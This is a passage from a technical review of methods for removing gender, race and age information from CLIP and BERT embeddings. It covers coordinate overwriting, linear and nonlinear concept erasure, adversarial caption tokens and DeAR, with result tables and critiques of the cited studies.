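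The number of directions to remove depends partly on the method used to find them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the iterative method with a single projection based on the groups' average embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, although the iterative method did better on a standard test of word associations. A classifier's direction may differ from the line between the two groups' averages, because the classifier gives extra weight to features that vary little within each group. Removing that direction can therefore leave a difference between the averages, which the next classifier uses. A single projection that removes this difference takes away what a linear classifier needs, as the next section explains in detail.

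### Where CLIP keeps gender, race and age

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested whether coordinates are the right thing to edit. SFID assumes that different attributes use different coordinates, that an attribute uses the same coordinates in every collection of photographs, and that the selected coordinates hold most of the information. The study checked all three assumptions on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 512 coordinates.

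Zhao and colleagues trained separate random forests on FairFace to predict gender, race and age, and listed the 100 most important coordinates for each. Gender shared 37 coordinates with race and 31 with age, race and age shared 20, and 11 were on all three lists. Two random lists of 100 out of 512 coordinates would share 19.5 on average, so the overlap between race and age is about what chance would produce, and the overlaps with gender are less than twice that. The paper's description of this as severe entanglement is therefore too strong. The overlap is still a practical problem, because overwriting the 100 gender coordinates also overwrites more than a third of the most important ones for race.

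A test of the second assumption compared the gender coordinates found on FairFace with those found on FACET. The two top-50 lists shared 24 coordinates (4.9 expected by chance), and the two top-100 lists shared 40 (19.5 expected by chance). Part of the difference between the lists may come from the random forest rather than the photographs, since a forest can rank similar coordinates differently each time it is trained. Comparing lists from two random halves of FairFace would show how much.

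A correction fitted to one collection can fail on another. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with CLIP-clip and Chuang and colleagues' projection on three collections. The table gives gender MaxSkew@1000. ViT-B/16 is a version of CLIP that cuts pictures into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does.

| Model and test photographs | Uncorrected | CLIP-clip fitted on FairFace | CLIP-clip fitted on UTKFace | Caption projection |
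|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, FairFace | 0.218 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.161 |
| ViT-B/16, UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.179 |
| ViT-B/16, FACET | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.253 | 0.094 |
| ViT-B/32, UTKFace | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| ViT-B/32, FACET | 0.485 | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.417 |

With ViT-B/32, fitting CLIP-clip on UTKFace nearly doubled the skew on FairFace and raised it even on UTKFace. The caption projection uses no photographs, so it cannot overfit to a collection, but it improved results on FairFace and worsened them on UTKFace with both models. For age, Han and colleagues found that it raised ViT-B/32's skew on FairFace from 0.617 to 0.701, whereas Chuang and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.797 to 0.641 with the same model and collection. The uncorrected values differ, so the two teams probably used different captions.

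Neither method reduced skew much on FACET, whose images show whole people in everyday scenes instead of cropped faces. Some of that skew may come from the dataset itself, if it contains more men than women and the target is equal shares.

### What a probe can still read

To test the third assumption, Zhao and colleagues used SFID to overwrite 100 coordinates, twice as many as Jung and colleagues had, and trained linear probes on the resulting embeddings. They also trained probes on embeddings modified by their own method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD). SPD finds directions by iterative nullspace projection on labelled faces and removes a chosen number of those directions. Like SFID, it then fills in neutral values, giving every embedding the average, along the removed directions, of the faces that were hard for a random forest to classify. Because this addition is identical for all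 embeddings, a probe cannot use it to tell them apart.

Each column below shows how often a probe recognised an attribute after a correction aimed at that attribute.

| Correction | Gender | Race | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 70.9% | 59.6% |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
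| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Overwriting a fifth of the embedding lowered the probe's accuracy on gender by less than one point, as expected if many coordinates each carry a weak signal. Suppose each of 512 independent coordinates identified gender correctly only 53% of the time. A classifier that combined them optimally would be right about 95.5% of the time, and still about 93.6% of the time with 100 of them removed. Real coordinates are neither independent nor equally informative, but the arithmetic illustrates how little a probe depends on any hundred of them.

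Deleting five directions weakened the gender signal far more than deleting 100 coordinates, because a direction can combine weak signals from all the coordinates. Deleting only the first direction had little effect, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over several. That conclusion holds for directions found by their procedure, but a single direction chosen from the group averages might have removed much more, as the comparison on word embeddings showed.

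Even after the removal of ten gender directions, the probe predicted gender with 59.3% accuracy, above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing them hardly affected its accuracy for the other attributes, which stayed at 71.5% for race and 59.8% for age. However, removing ten race directions reduced its accuracy for gender to 68.3%, and removing ten age directions reduced it to 55.5%, lower than removing the gender directions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later directions mix several attributes. Such strong mixing is surprising, and the experiment is worth repeating with other models and faces.

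### Better scores with gender still readable

SFID clearly improved the usual fairness scores, though the probes show that it removed almost no gender information. Zhao and colleagues compared it with five-direction SPD on two tasks. In the first, the models sorted photographs from FACET into 52 occupations. The recall gap is the average difference between women and men in how often a model recognises their actual occupation. In the second, the models searched Flickr30K with neutral captions, and the last column gives the share of captions for which the right photograph came first.

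| Model | Correction | Recall gap (points) | Occupation accuracy | Skew@100 | Right photo first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 11.08 | 51.9% | 0.188 | 57.2% |
| | SFID | 9.63 | 50.9% | 0.141 | 56.9% |
| | SPD | 9.55 | 51.4% | 0.118 | 57.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 11.60 | 52.2% | 0.172 | 58.9% |
| | SFID | 10.15 | 52.1% | 0.074 | 58.5% |
| | SPD | 9.94 | 51.3% | 0.070 | 59.7% |
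| XVLM | None | 11.72 | 55.7% | 0.236 | 80.8% |
| | SFID | 9.91 | 53.7% | 0.203 | 78.0% |
| | SPD | 9.85 | 54.3% | 0.186 | 79.1% |

The formula that both teams print for the recall gap measures the difference between the share of all women and the share of all men who receive each label. With 52 occupations, that difference can average at most 2/52, or 3.8 points. The values in the table must therefore be gaps in recall, as Jung and colleagues describe them in words. The rows for SFID and the uncorrected models are identical to the results that Jung and colleagues had already published, in which SFID replaced 50 coordinates.

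For ViT-B/32, replacing 50 coordinates cut the skew by 57%, while replacing 100 left gender readable by a probe at 94.0%. These results are compatible because the results for a neutral caption may depend little on gender information that a probe can still detect. SFID also edits the captions, and a probe on photographs doesn't measure the effect of that change. The low skew shows only that results for the tested captions now depend less on gender.

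SPD beat SFID on both fairness measures with all three models, but often by very little. For ViT-B/32, it lowered the probe's accuracy for gender from 94.0% to 67.7%. Yet the skew fell only from 0.074 to 0.070 and the recall gap from 10.15 to 9.94 points, and both drops are far smaller than the error margins. The clearest gain was in search with ResNet-50, where the skew fell from 0.141 to 0.118.

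There are two plausible reasons why a much deeper removal made so little difference. The tested captions may have depended only slightly on gender after SFID was applied. Or the removal may have been less deep than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues learned the directions and ran the probes on FairFace, while the two tasks use photographs of whole people, in which clothes and bodies also reveal gender. Running the same probes on corrected FACET embeddings would help decide between these explanations.

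Every correction left most of the recall gap in place. With ViT-B/32, 86% of it remained after SPD. Similarly, in the experiment on CLIP's attention heads, neutralising the strongest gender signals barely weakened the link between gender and predicted occupation. Some of the gap may come from proxies such as uniforms and workplaces, or from photographs of one gender being harder to classify. Removing gender directions learned from faces would not necessarily affect either.

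Removing more directions didn't eliminate the skew in search results. With ResNet-50, the skew fell from 0.161 with one direction removed to 0.118 with five, but only to 0.117 with ten. Going from five to ten also reduced the share of captions for which the right photograph ranked first, from 57.0% to 55.3%.

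## What linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves readable

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. They also derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. This single edit can achieve what iterative projection needs many rounds to do.

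A constant guess gives the same prediction for every photograph. If 60% of the people in a collection are women, the best constant guess is a 60% chance of "woman". A classifier beats this guess if its average loss, the penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions, is lower. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the logarithmic loss that researchers normally use to train probes. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions.

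### Why equal averages defeat a linear classifier

A linear classifier turns an embedding *x* into a prediction *b* + *Wx*, where *W* contains its weights and *b* is fixed. The right answer is the same for all the women in a collection, so by convexity their average loss is at least the loss of their average prediction (Jensen's inequality). Because the classifier is linear, their average prediction equals its prediction for their average embedding. Applying this to every group *g*, with share *p<sub>g</sub>* and average embedding *μ<sub>g</sub>*, gives

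$$\text{average loss}\ \ge\ \sum_g p_g\,L(b+W\mu_g,\,g)$$

If all the averages are the same vector *μ*, the right-hand side is the loss from predicting *b* + *Wμ* for everyone. This constant prediction does at least as well as the classifier.

If two groups with shares *p* and 1 − *p* have different averages, *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>0</sub>, a linear probe can use the difference to do better than the best constant guess. Starting from that guess, adding a small weight *t* along *μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub> lowers the logarithmic loss by about *t* *p*(1 − *p*)‖*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>‖².

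### The smallest edit

Many edits equalise the averages, including the useless one that sets every embedding to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the linear edit with the smallest average squared change. For two groups, its formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Here *δ* is the difference between the group averages, *μ* is the overall average, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The edit moves each embedding parallel to the line joining the two averages, and the fraction determines how far.

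Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the groups' means differ only in the first. An ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to 0 for everyone. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of the first from the second and has the same mean in every group. The average squared change is 0.36 with LEACE and 1 with the projection.

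For k groups, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions, which means at most one for two genders and six for FairFace's seven race groups. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some of the part-of-speech information readable.

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. Linear probes then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings. Erasure makes the average embedding the same for women and men overall, but the averages can still differ within a profession, and a newly trained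 classifier can use those differences.

The edit can even create such differences if it is fitted on an unbalanced sample. Suppose 80% of the women in the sample are nurses but only 20% of the men, and one coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. If the other coordinates reveal gender perfectly, LEACE subtracts 0.3 from every woman's value and adds 0.3 to every man's. Both averages are now 0.5, but female nurses have 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, so a search for nurses would favour men. Fitting the edit on a sample where gender and occupation are unrelated avoids this problem.

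### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Suppose an embedding is a single number. Half the members of group A are at −1 and half at +1, and everyone in group B is at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained with logarithmic loss learns a weight of zero. But squaring the number gives 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, which identifies the group perfectly.

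A neural network can use the absolute value of *x* instead of its square, which works just as well. Two of the network's simplest units, one computing max(0, *x*) and the other max(0, −*x*), add up to that absolute value. So a neural network trained on linearly corrected embeddings, like the stock-photo site's click predictor, can learn to recover gender whenever it helps the prediction.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of the information that linear erasure hides from linear classifiers in real embeddings. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found a single direction in GloVe word embeddings whose removal hid gender from linear classifiers, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. The paper therefore advises passing linearly corrected embeddings only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network. In *Kernelized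 Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) recovered gender from GloVe and BERT representations with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure.

### A linear classifier with more than two labels

Linear erasure does not guarantee that an attribute stays hidden when a later classifier chooses among several labels. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call embeddings guarded if a given family of classifiers cannot predict the attribute from them. For log-linear guardedness, that family is the classifiers that compute linear scores and turn them into probabilities, as most probes do. They asked whether the output of a later classifier, trained for another task, could still reveal the attribute.

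A later classifier with two labels provably cannot reveal more than the guard allows, provided that the models express only two levels of confidence. With four labels, the protection can fail completely. For example, women could be at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point, so that both groups average (0, 0). A classifier with one label for each point computes four linear scores and picks the highest. Because picking the highest is a nonlinear step, the chosen label reveals the person's gender.

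CLIP's zero-shot classification works the same way, with captions as the labels. Equalising the average embeddings of women and men therefore does not ensure that both groups receive each label equally often.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT representations of biographies until linear models could predict it at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the larger group. Classifiers then trained to distinguish pairs of professions leaked little gender information, but classifiers with 4 to 8 labels could leak almost all of it if the labels were chosen for that purpose. Ordinary occupation labels may leak much less.

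### Erasing with kernels

One way to remove nonlinear information is to add nonlinear features and then erase linearly. In the example with groups A and B, we could represent each person by both *x* and *x*². The groups' averages of *x*² are 1 and 0, so a linear method would detect and remove the difference. A kernel makes this possible for very many features at once, because it is a formula that gives the similarity of two points based on their extra features without computing those features.

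*Kernelized Concept Erasure* trains a classifier and a projection against each other in a kernel's feature space. The classifier learns to predict gender, and the projection learns to remove the direction that the classifier uses. A neural network then learns to reproduce the projection's effect on the original embeddings. This protected gender information from classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it.

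A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Group A stays at −1 and +1, but half of group B is now at 0, a quarter at −√2 and a quarter at +√2. *x* still averages 0 and *x*² averages 1 in both groups, so a method that equalises only these two averages has nothing left to remove. But *x*⁴ averages 1 in A and 2 in B, and a classifier that uses it can tell the groups apart. To protect against every classifier, the whole distribution of embeddings must be the same in each group, which means that embedding and group are statistically independent.

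### The limits of perfect erasure

Independence may be impossible without losing useful information. If *X* is the original embedding, *C* the group and *Z* an edited embedding independent of *C*, then *Z* can retain at most

$$I(X;Z)\le H(X\mid C)$$

The left side is the information that *Z* carries about *X*, and the right side is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once the group is known. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that an edit can reach this limit if everything else in the embedding is unrelated to the group. In simulations where one useful feature was related to the group, their method hid the group at every strength of the relationship but preserved less of the feature as the relationship grew stronger. Clothing and hairstyle could be such features in photographs.

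Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical procedure can stop every nonlinear classifier from predicting the attribute without damaging the embeddings, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They point out that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an erasure function that is guaranteed to be perfect, but only if the embeddings take finitely many values and their distribution is known. This distribution is hard to estimate from a small sample, and new photographs constantly produce embeddings that no sample contains.

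### Nonlinear methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to approximate independence. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, and they describe the general problem as still largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, repeatedly train a small network to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence between embedding and group, while keeping the new embedding closely related to the old one. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and group are independent. On three text datasets, the best earlier methods left the attribute readable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator reduced this to about chance.

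Simai and colleagues also reduce HSIC, but they preserve the other information differently. Their encoder compresses each embedding into a code, and a decoder must reconstruct the original from the code and the group label. Since the decoder receives the group separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. They compared their method with Obliviator on BERT biographies, using nonlinear probes:

| Edit | Gender read correctly | Profession read correctly |
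|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 80.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.7% | about 30% |

Hiding gender from nonlinear probes lowered accuracy on professions by at least 6 points, whereas LEACE lowered it by 2 points in its own paper's test, which used linear classifiers. The losses depend on the language model. In Simai and colleagues' test on DeepSeek embeddings, accuracy on professions fell from 84.8% to 76.3%, and gender could be predicted with about 57% accuracy.

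Their guarantee applies only if the decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly and the code is exactly independent of the group, and training doesn't ensure either. They tested for remaining dependence in two collections of tweets, using dialect as a stand-in for race. The test compares the measured dependence with the dependence found after shuffling the group labels at random. With samples of 1,000 tweets, it never detected dependence in 20 attempts per collection. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence 13 times in one collection and 10 times in the other. The code therefore still contained a little information about the group, which a company with millions of examples could detect more easily.

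Whether an attribute seems to have been erased also depends on the probe. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments with a simpler form of erasure, neural-network probes performed at chance while a kernel classifier still read the attribute with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the kernel classifier, which shows that the attribute had been present earlier but the networks had failed to learn it.

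### Evidence from images

All these tests of kernel and other nonlinear erasure used text representations, so they don't directly show how much a nonlinear edit would harm CLIP's performance. A code like Simai and colleagues' would also be hard to use for search, because it has its own coordinates and cannot be compared with CLIP's caption embeddings. A search system would first have to decode every photograph's code with the same group label, and decoding errors could change the order of the results.

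*CLIP-Lite* (2021) adds a little evidence on linear erasure in images to the X-ray study by Askari and Golnari, in which a nonlinear probe could still partly read patients' sex. It presents an image-text model related to CLIP and tests the effect of removing a gender direction from image embeddings. The test used 16,225 photographs of men and 6,601 of women, with ten captions mentioning men and ten mentioning women. For each caption, the researchers averaged the scores of the ten best-matching photographs of each gender, and the two averages became roughly equal after the edit. This supports the linear theory but doesn't show whether a nonlinear classifier could still detect gender.

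### How much linear erasure protects direct matching

The best argument for linear erasure is that direct matching is also linear. For a fixed caption *v* and image embeddings *u* of length 1, the score is *u*·*v*. If images of women and men have the same average embedding, they have the same average score for every possible caption, whereas a benchmark can only check the captions on its list. A nonlinear trace of gender, like the one in the example with groups A and B, cannot change these averages.

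A search for "a photo of a woman" needs the gender information in the photographs, so developers can correct neutral captions instead of the photographs. They do this by removing the component of each caption's embedding that lies along the difference between the average image embeddings of women and men.

Editing the photograph embeddings also changes their lengths, and cosine similarity divides by those lengths. Suppose women and men both have an average dot product of 0.20 with a caption of length 1, but the edited embeddings have length 1.0 for women and 0.9 for men. The average cosine score is then 0.20 for women and 0.22 for men. Ranking by the dot product preserves the guarantee of equal averages.

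A more serious limitation is that groups with equal average scores can have different distributions, and a search shows only the highest-scoring results. In the original example, the averages are equal, but a cut-off at 0.5 admits half of group A and nobody from group B. If the groups are equally large, this cut-off also identifies the group correctly in 75% of cases. It can beat guessing because accuracy, unlike the losses in the theorem, is not convex.

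*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* contains a stricter condition that does cover cut-offs. If two groups are the same size and no linear classifier can tell them apart with more than 50% + *ε* accuracy, the shares of the two groups that pass any linear cut-off differ by at most 2*ε*. With *ε* = 1%, that is 2 percentage points. But if a search shows only the top 1% of a collection, a 2-point difference allows every result to come from one group.

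For the whole ranking to be fair in every caption direction, the groups must have the same score distribution in each one. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, their embeddings would then have identical distributions, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could tell the groups apart. Fully protecting direct matching in every direction is therefore as demanding as perfect nonlinear erasure.

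## Corrections trained against an attribute classifier

Developers can also train a correction until a classifier no longer recognises the attribute, without first working out which directions to delete. Two methods applied this approach to CLIP in 2022 and 2023. The first adds learned inputs to the captions, and the second adjusts the photographs' embeddings. Newer methods score better than both on the usual measures, but researchers still use them as baselines, as in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026).

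### Learned tokens in front of the caption

A text encoder processes a caption as a series of tokens, each a list of numbers that stands for a word or part of a word. Berg and colleagues put two extra tokens in front of every neutral caption. These tokens don't have to match any real word, so training can set their numbers freely while the rest of CLIP stays frozen.

The tokens learn by adversarial training, in which two components with opposite goals take turns. The opponent, called the adversary, is a small neural network that tries to predict a person's gender. Its only input is the list of match scores between the person's photograph and ten captions, such as "a photo of a smart person". For each photograph its loss is

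$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\ln p(\text{correct gender})$$

where *p* is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer. Training adjusts the adversary to lower this loss and the tokens to raise it. The tokens must also keep images and texts well matched, so a second term applies CLIP's own contrastive loss to ordinary captioned photographs from Flickr30K. Altogether, the tokens minimise

$$L_{\text{tokens}}=-L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{itc}}$$

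with λ = 0.05 in the main experiment. (The paper prints a plus sign before the first term, but its text explains that the tokens maximise the adversary's loss.)

Without the second term, the model can collapse by giving every photograph the same score for every caption. The adversary could then only guess, but the model would be useless for search. Berg and colleagues tried the adversarial loss alone on different parts of CLIP. CIFAR-100 is a test with a hundred categories of small pictures.

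| Part trained | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | Caption search | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 86.1% | 66.5% |
| Two added tokens | 0.073 | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Projection into the shared space | 0.642 | 62.3% | 40.6% |
| Text encoder | 0.691 | 67.8% | 43.4% |
| Both encoders | 0.688 | 18.6% | 6.6% |

The skews in the last three rows are close to the maximum of 0.693, so almost all of the top 1,000 faces had the same gender. The scores therefore still contain information about gender. This is probably because an adversary has a higher loss when it confidently mistakes women for men than when it guesses, so training can give women the scores that the adversary classifies as male. The current adversary then misclassifies them, but the two groups remain as easy to tell apart as before.

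Training only the tokens avoided this outcome but still reduced caption-search performance by a quarter. Most of that drop came from merely adding the tokens. Putting two blank tokens in front of each caption, with no training, lowered caption search from 85.9% to 70.1%.

With both terms in the loss, MaxSkew fell from 0.233 to 0.113, caption search rose to 88.5%, and ImageNet accuracy changed by only about 1%. The improvement in caption search comes from the extra training on Flickr30K, since tokens trained with the contrastive loss alone reached 90.6%. Compared with those tokens, hiding gender lowered caption search by about two points. This is still a better tradeoff than CLIP-clip's mild setting, which reached a similar skew but lowered caption search by about three points.

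### Other faces, attributes and captions

The tokens worked less well on datasets they weren't trained on. Tokens trained on FairFace reduced gender MaxSkew by 69% on FairFace and by 37% on UTKFace, where it was already low. They also made a second measure, which covers the whole ranking, 17% worse on UTKFace. Tokens trained on UTKFace reduced MaxSkew by 35% on UTKFace but by only 8% on FairFace.

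Training against gender also reduced the racial skew on FairFace by 40%, which Berg and colleagues find encouraging. However, the 69% reduction for gender in the same comparison matches the figure for the tokens trained with the adversarial loss alone, which had damaged caption search. Part of the improvement for race may therefore reflect worse matching, because skew falls for every attribute as a ranking comes closer to a random draw from a balanced collection.

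The choice of captions mattered even more. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, tested the tokens on FairFace with neutral captions of three kinds:

| Captions | Uncorrected | Learned tokens | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.229 | 0.123 | 0.089 |
| Occupations | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.145 |
| Activities | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.077 |

The tokens nearly halved gender MaxSkew for adjectives but barely helped with occupations and did nothing for activities. All ten captions in their adversarial training described people with adjectives, so nothing in that training discouraged the model from linking gender to occupations or activities.

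SANER trains a small network, without an adversary, to adjust the embedding of a neutral caption such as "A person is eating salad" until it is equally similar to the versions with "woman" and "man". This doesn't need photographs labelled by gender, so SANER can learn from the varied captions of an ordinary image collection. That variety probably explains much of its advantage.

### DeAR

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, corrected the photographs' embeddings instead of the captions. DeAR stands for Debiasing with Additive Residuals. It adds a learned adjustment, the residual, to each embedding *x*:

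$$x'=x+R(x)$$

*R* is a single linear layer. Before training it, Seth and colleagues trained a neural network on FairFace embeddings to predict race, gender and age group. They then froze this classifier and trained *R* to confuse it, using the loss

$$L=\|x-x'\|+\sum_a \max_c p_a(c)-w\sum_a L_a$$

where *a* runs over the three attributes and *p<sub>a</sub>*(*c*) is the probability that the classifier gives to group *c*.

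The first term, the reconstruction loss, keeps the new embedding close to the old one so that it still matches the right captions. The second penalises the classifier's confidence by adding up the highest probability it gives to any group of each attribute. The last term subtracts the classifier's own loss, *L<sub>a</sub>*, so *R* lowers the total loss by making the classifier wrong.

DeAR needs the confidence term because rewarding errors alone would make women look like men to the classifier, and Seth and colleagues observed such flips. If the classifier gives "woman" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a woman, its loss is 0.01. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01, so rewarding errors alone favours the last case. The confidence term is 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99 in the same three cases, so it favours the middle one, where the classifier is unsure. Seth and colleagues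 gave this term a weight of 1 and the reward for errors a weight *w* of only 0.0001.

Seth and colleagues also tried training the classifier and *R* together, as Berg and colleagues had done with their adversary and tokens. The training did not converge, and in one test racial skew rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Their evidence that a linear layer can isolate gender is weak. They took 10,000 pairs of photographs, each with one woman and one man, and fitted a linear function from the difference between the two image embeddings to the difference between the embeddings of the captions "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man". The relative error was below one in a million. But the caption difference is the same for every pair, so if the function includes a constant term, it can reproduce that difference perfectly without using the photographs.

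### Testing people in context

A cropped face doesn't show a person's job, so differences in how well faces match "a photo of a doctor" are hard to interpret. Seth and colleagues therefore collected PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association), a set of 4,934 web photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as a laboratory, a kitchen or a roadside. The labels record each person's apparent gender, race (one of five groups) and age (young or old). Each scene has its own positive and negative captions, such as "Photo of a genius" and "Photo of a bio-terrorist" for people in a laboratory.

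The table shows MaxSkew for CLIP before and after DeAR. Here the target for each group is its share of the collection.

| Attribute and captions | FairFace, top 1,000 | PATA, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, positive | 0.48 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Age, negative | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.12 |
| Race, positive | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.23 |
| Race, negative | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| Gender, positive | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.10 |
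| Gender, negative | 0.36 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.23 |

DeAR helped much more on FairFace than on PATA, where the skew in negative captions about race fell by 7%. FairFace supplied the training faces for both the classifier and the residual.

A second version of the measure counts every photograph that scores at least 0.1 with a caption. By this measure, age skew on FairFace fell from 0.36 to 0.10 for positive captions but only from 0.54 to 0.45 for negative ones. On PATA, race skew for positive captions stayed at 0.16. The two versions can give very different results for the same correction. Gender skew for negative captions on FairFace fell by 61% among the top 1,000 photographs but only from 0.22 to 0.21 among those that met the threshold.

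### Where DeAR failed

Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the threshold, the number of top results and the wording of the captions. Even "business" and "business-person" gave different results.

They also report that DeAR sometimes overshot. With ALBEF, another image-text model, positive captions on PATA originally favoured young people. After the correction they favoured old people, and the skew rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34. With the FLAVA model, the race group most favoured for positive captions changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian, and the skew rose from 0.31 to 0.37. With the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the age skew for negative captions on PATA rose from 0.23 to 0.29. Seth and colleagues blame inaccurate classifiers for these failures, but they did not test whether a better classifier would prevent them.

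General accuracy also fell. On ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/32 dropped from 58.1% to 55.8%. The paper reports a loss of 2.24 points for ViT-L/14, but the accuracies it lists, 71.22% and 66.43%, differ by 4.79 points. On CIFAR-100, the error rate for the category "man" rose from 45% to 71%.

Seth and colleagues present that last result as proof that the method works, since errors increased only for categories of people. This is reasonable for tasks that don't require the model to recognise a man, but someone who searches for "a photo of a man" will get worse results. Hirota and colleagues criticise DeAR for removing an attribute even when it is plainly relevant. This problem is easier to avoid with Berg and colleagues' tokens, because a search engine can leave them out whenever a caption specifies gender.

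### Results from other researchers

Jung and colleagues reran DeAR in 2024 as a comparison for SFID, their method of overwriting coordinates. They measured skew in the top 100 results on Flickr30K and the recall gap between women and men for occupations on FACET.

| Model | Skew: uncorrected | DeAR | SFID | Recall gap: uncorrected | DeAR | SFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.188 | 0.182 | 0.141 | 11.08 | 10.04 | 9.63 |
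| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.172 | 0.139 | 0.074 | 11.60 | 10.37 | 10.15 |
| XVLM | 0.236 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 11.72 | 11.26 | 9.91 |

DeAR lowered every value, but only slightly. The skews varied so much between subsets of photographs, with standard deviations of about 0.1, that its gains in search could be due to chance.

Jung and colleagues also extended DeAR to tasks outside its original design. In image captioning, it worsened a combined measure of gender errors for both models tested. The worst result came from the image generator SDXL with prompts like "a photo of a woman who works as a nurse". SDXL produced the wrong gender in 2.4% of cases without a correction and in 44.6% with DeAR. Almost all the errors came from prompts for one gender, which failed about 89% of the time. When the prompt specified only "a person", DeAR raised the more common gender's average share of the images from 83% to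 nearly 100%. The changes were small with another generator, CoDi. Jung and colleagues attribute DeAR's unreliability to how sensitive adversarial training is to its settings.

Both DeAR and the learned tokens correct only one side of the image-text comparison, which may be another weakness. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that this moves image and text embeddings apart and so harms matching. They found that the biases on the two sides differ. For example, CLIP's image embeddings linked men with careers, while the clearest biases in its text embeddings concerned race and the link between gender and science.

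Their own method subtracts a learned bias component from both sides and trains the two components to resemble each other. It lowered ViT-B/16's gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.080 and reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. Without the alignment step, the skew was 0.095 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points, so alignment made little difference for gender. It mattered more for age, where the skew fell from 0.657 to 0.608 with alignment but rose to 0.691 without it. Zhang and colleagues did not test DeAR or the learned tokens, so their explanation for these two methods remains a hypothesis.

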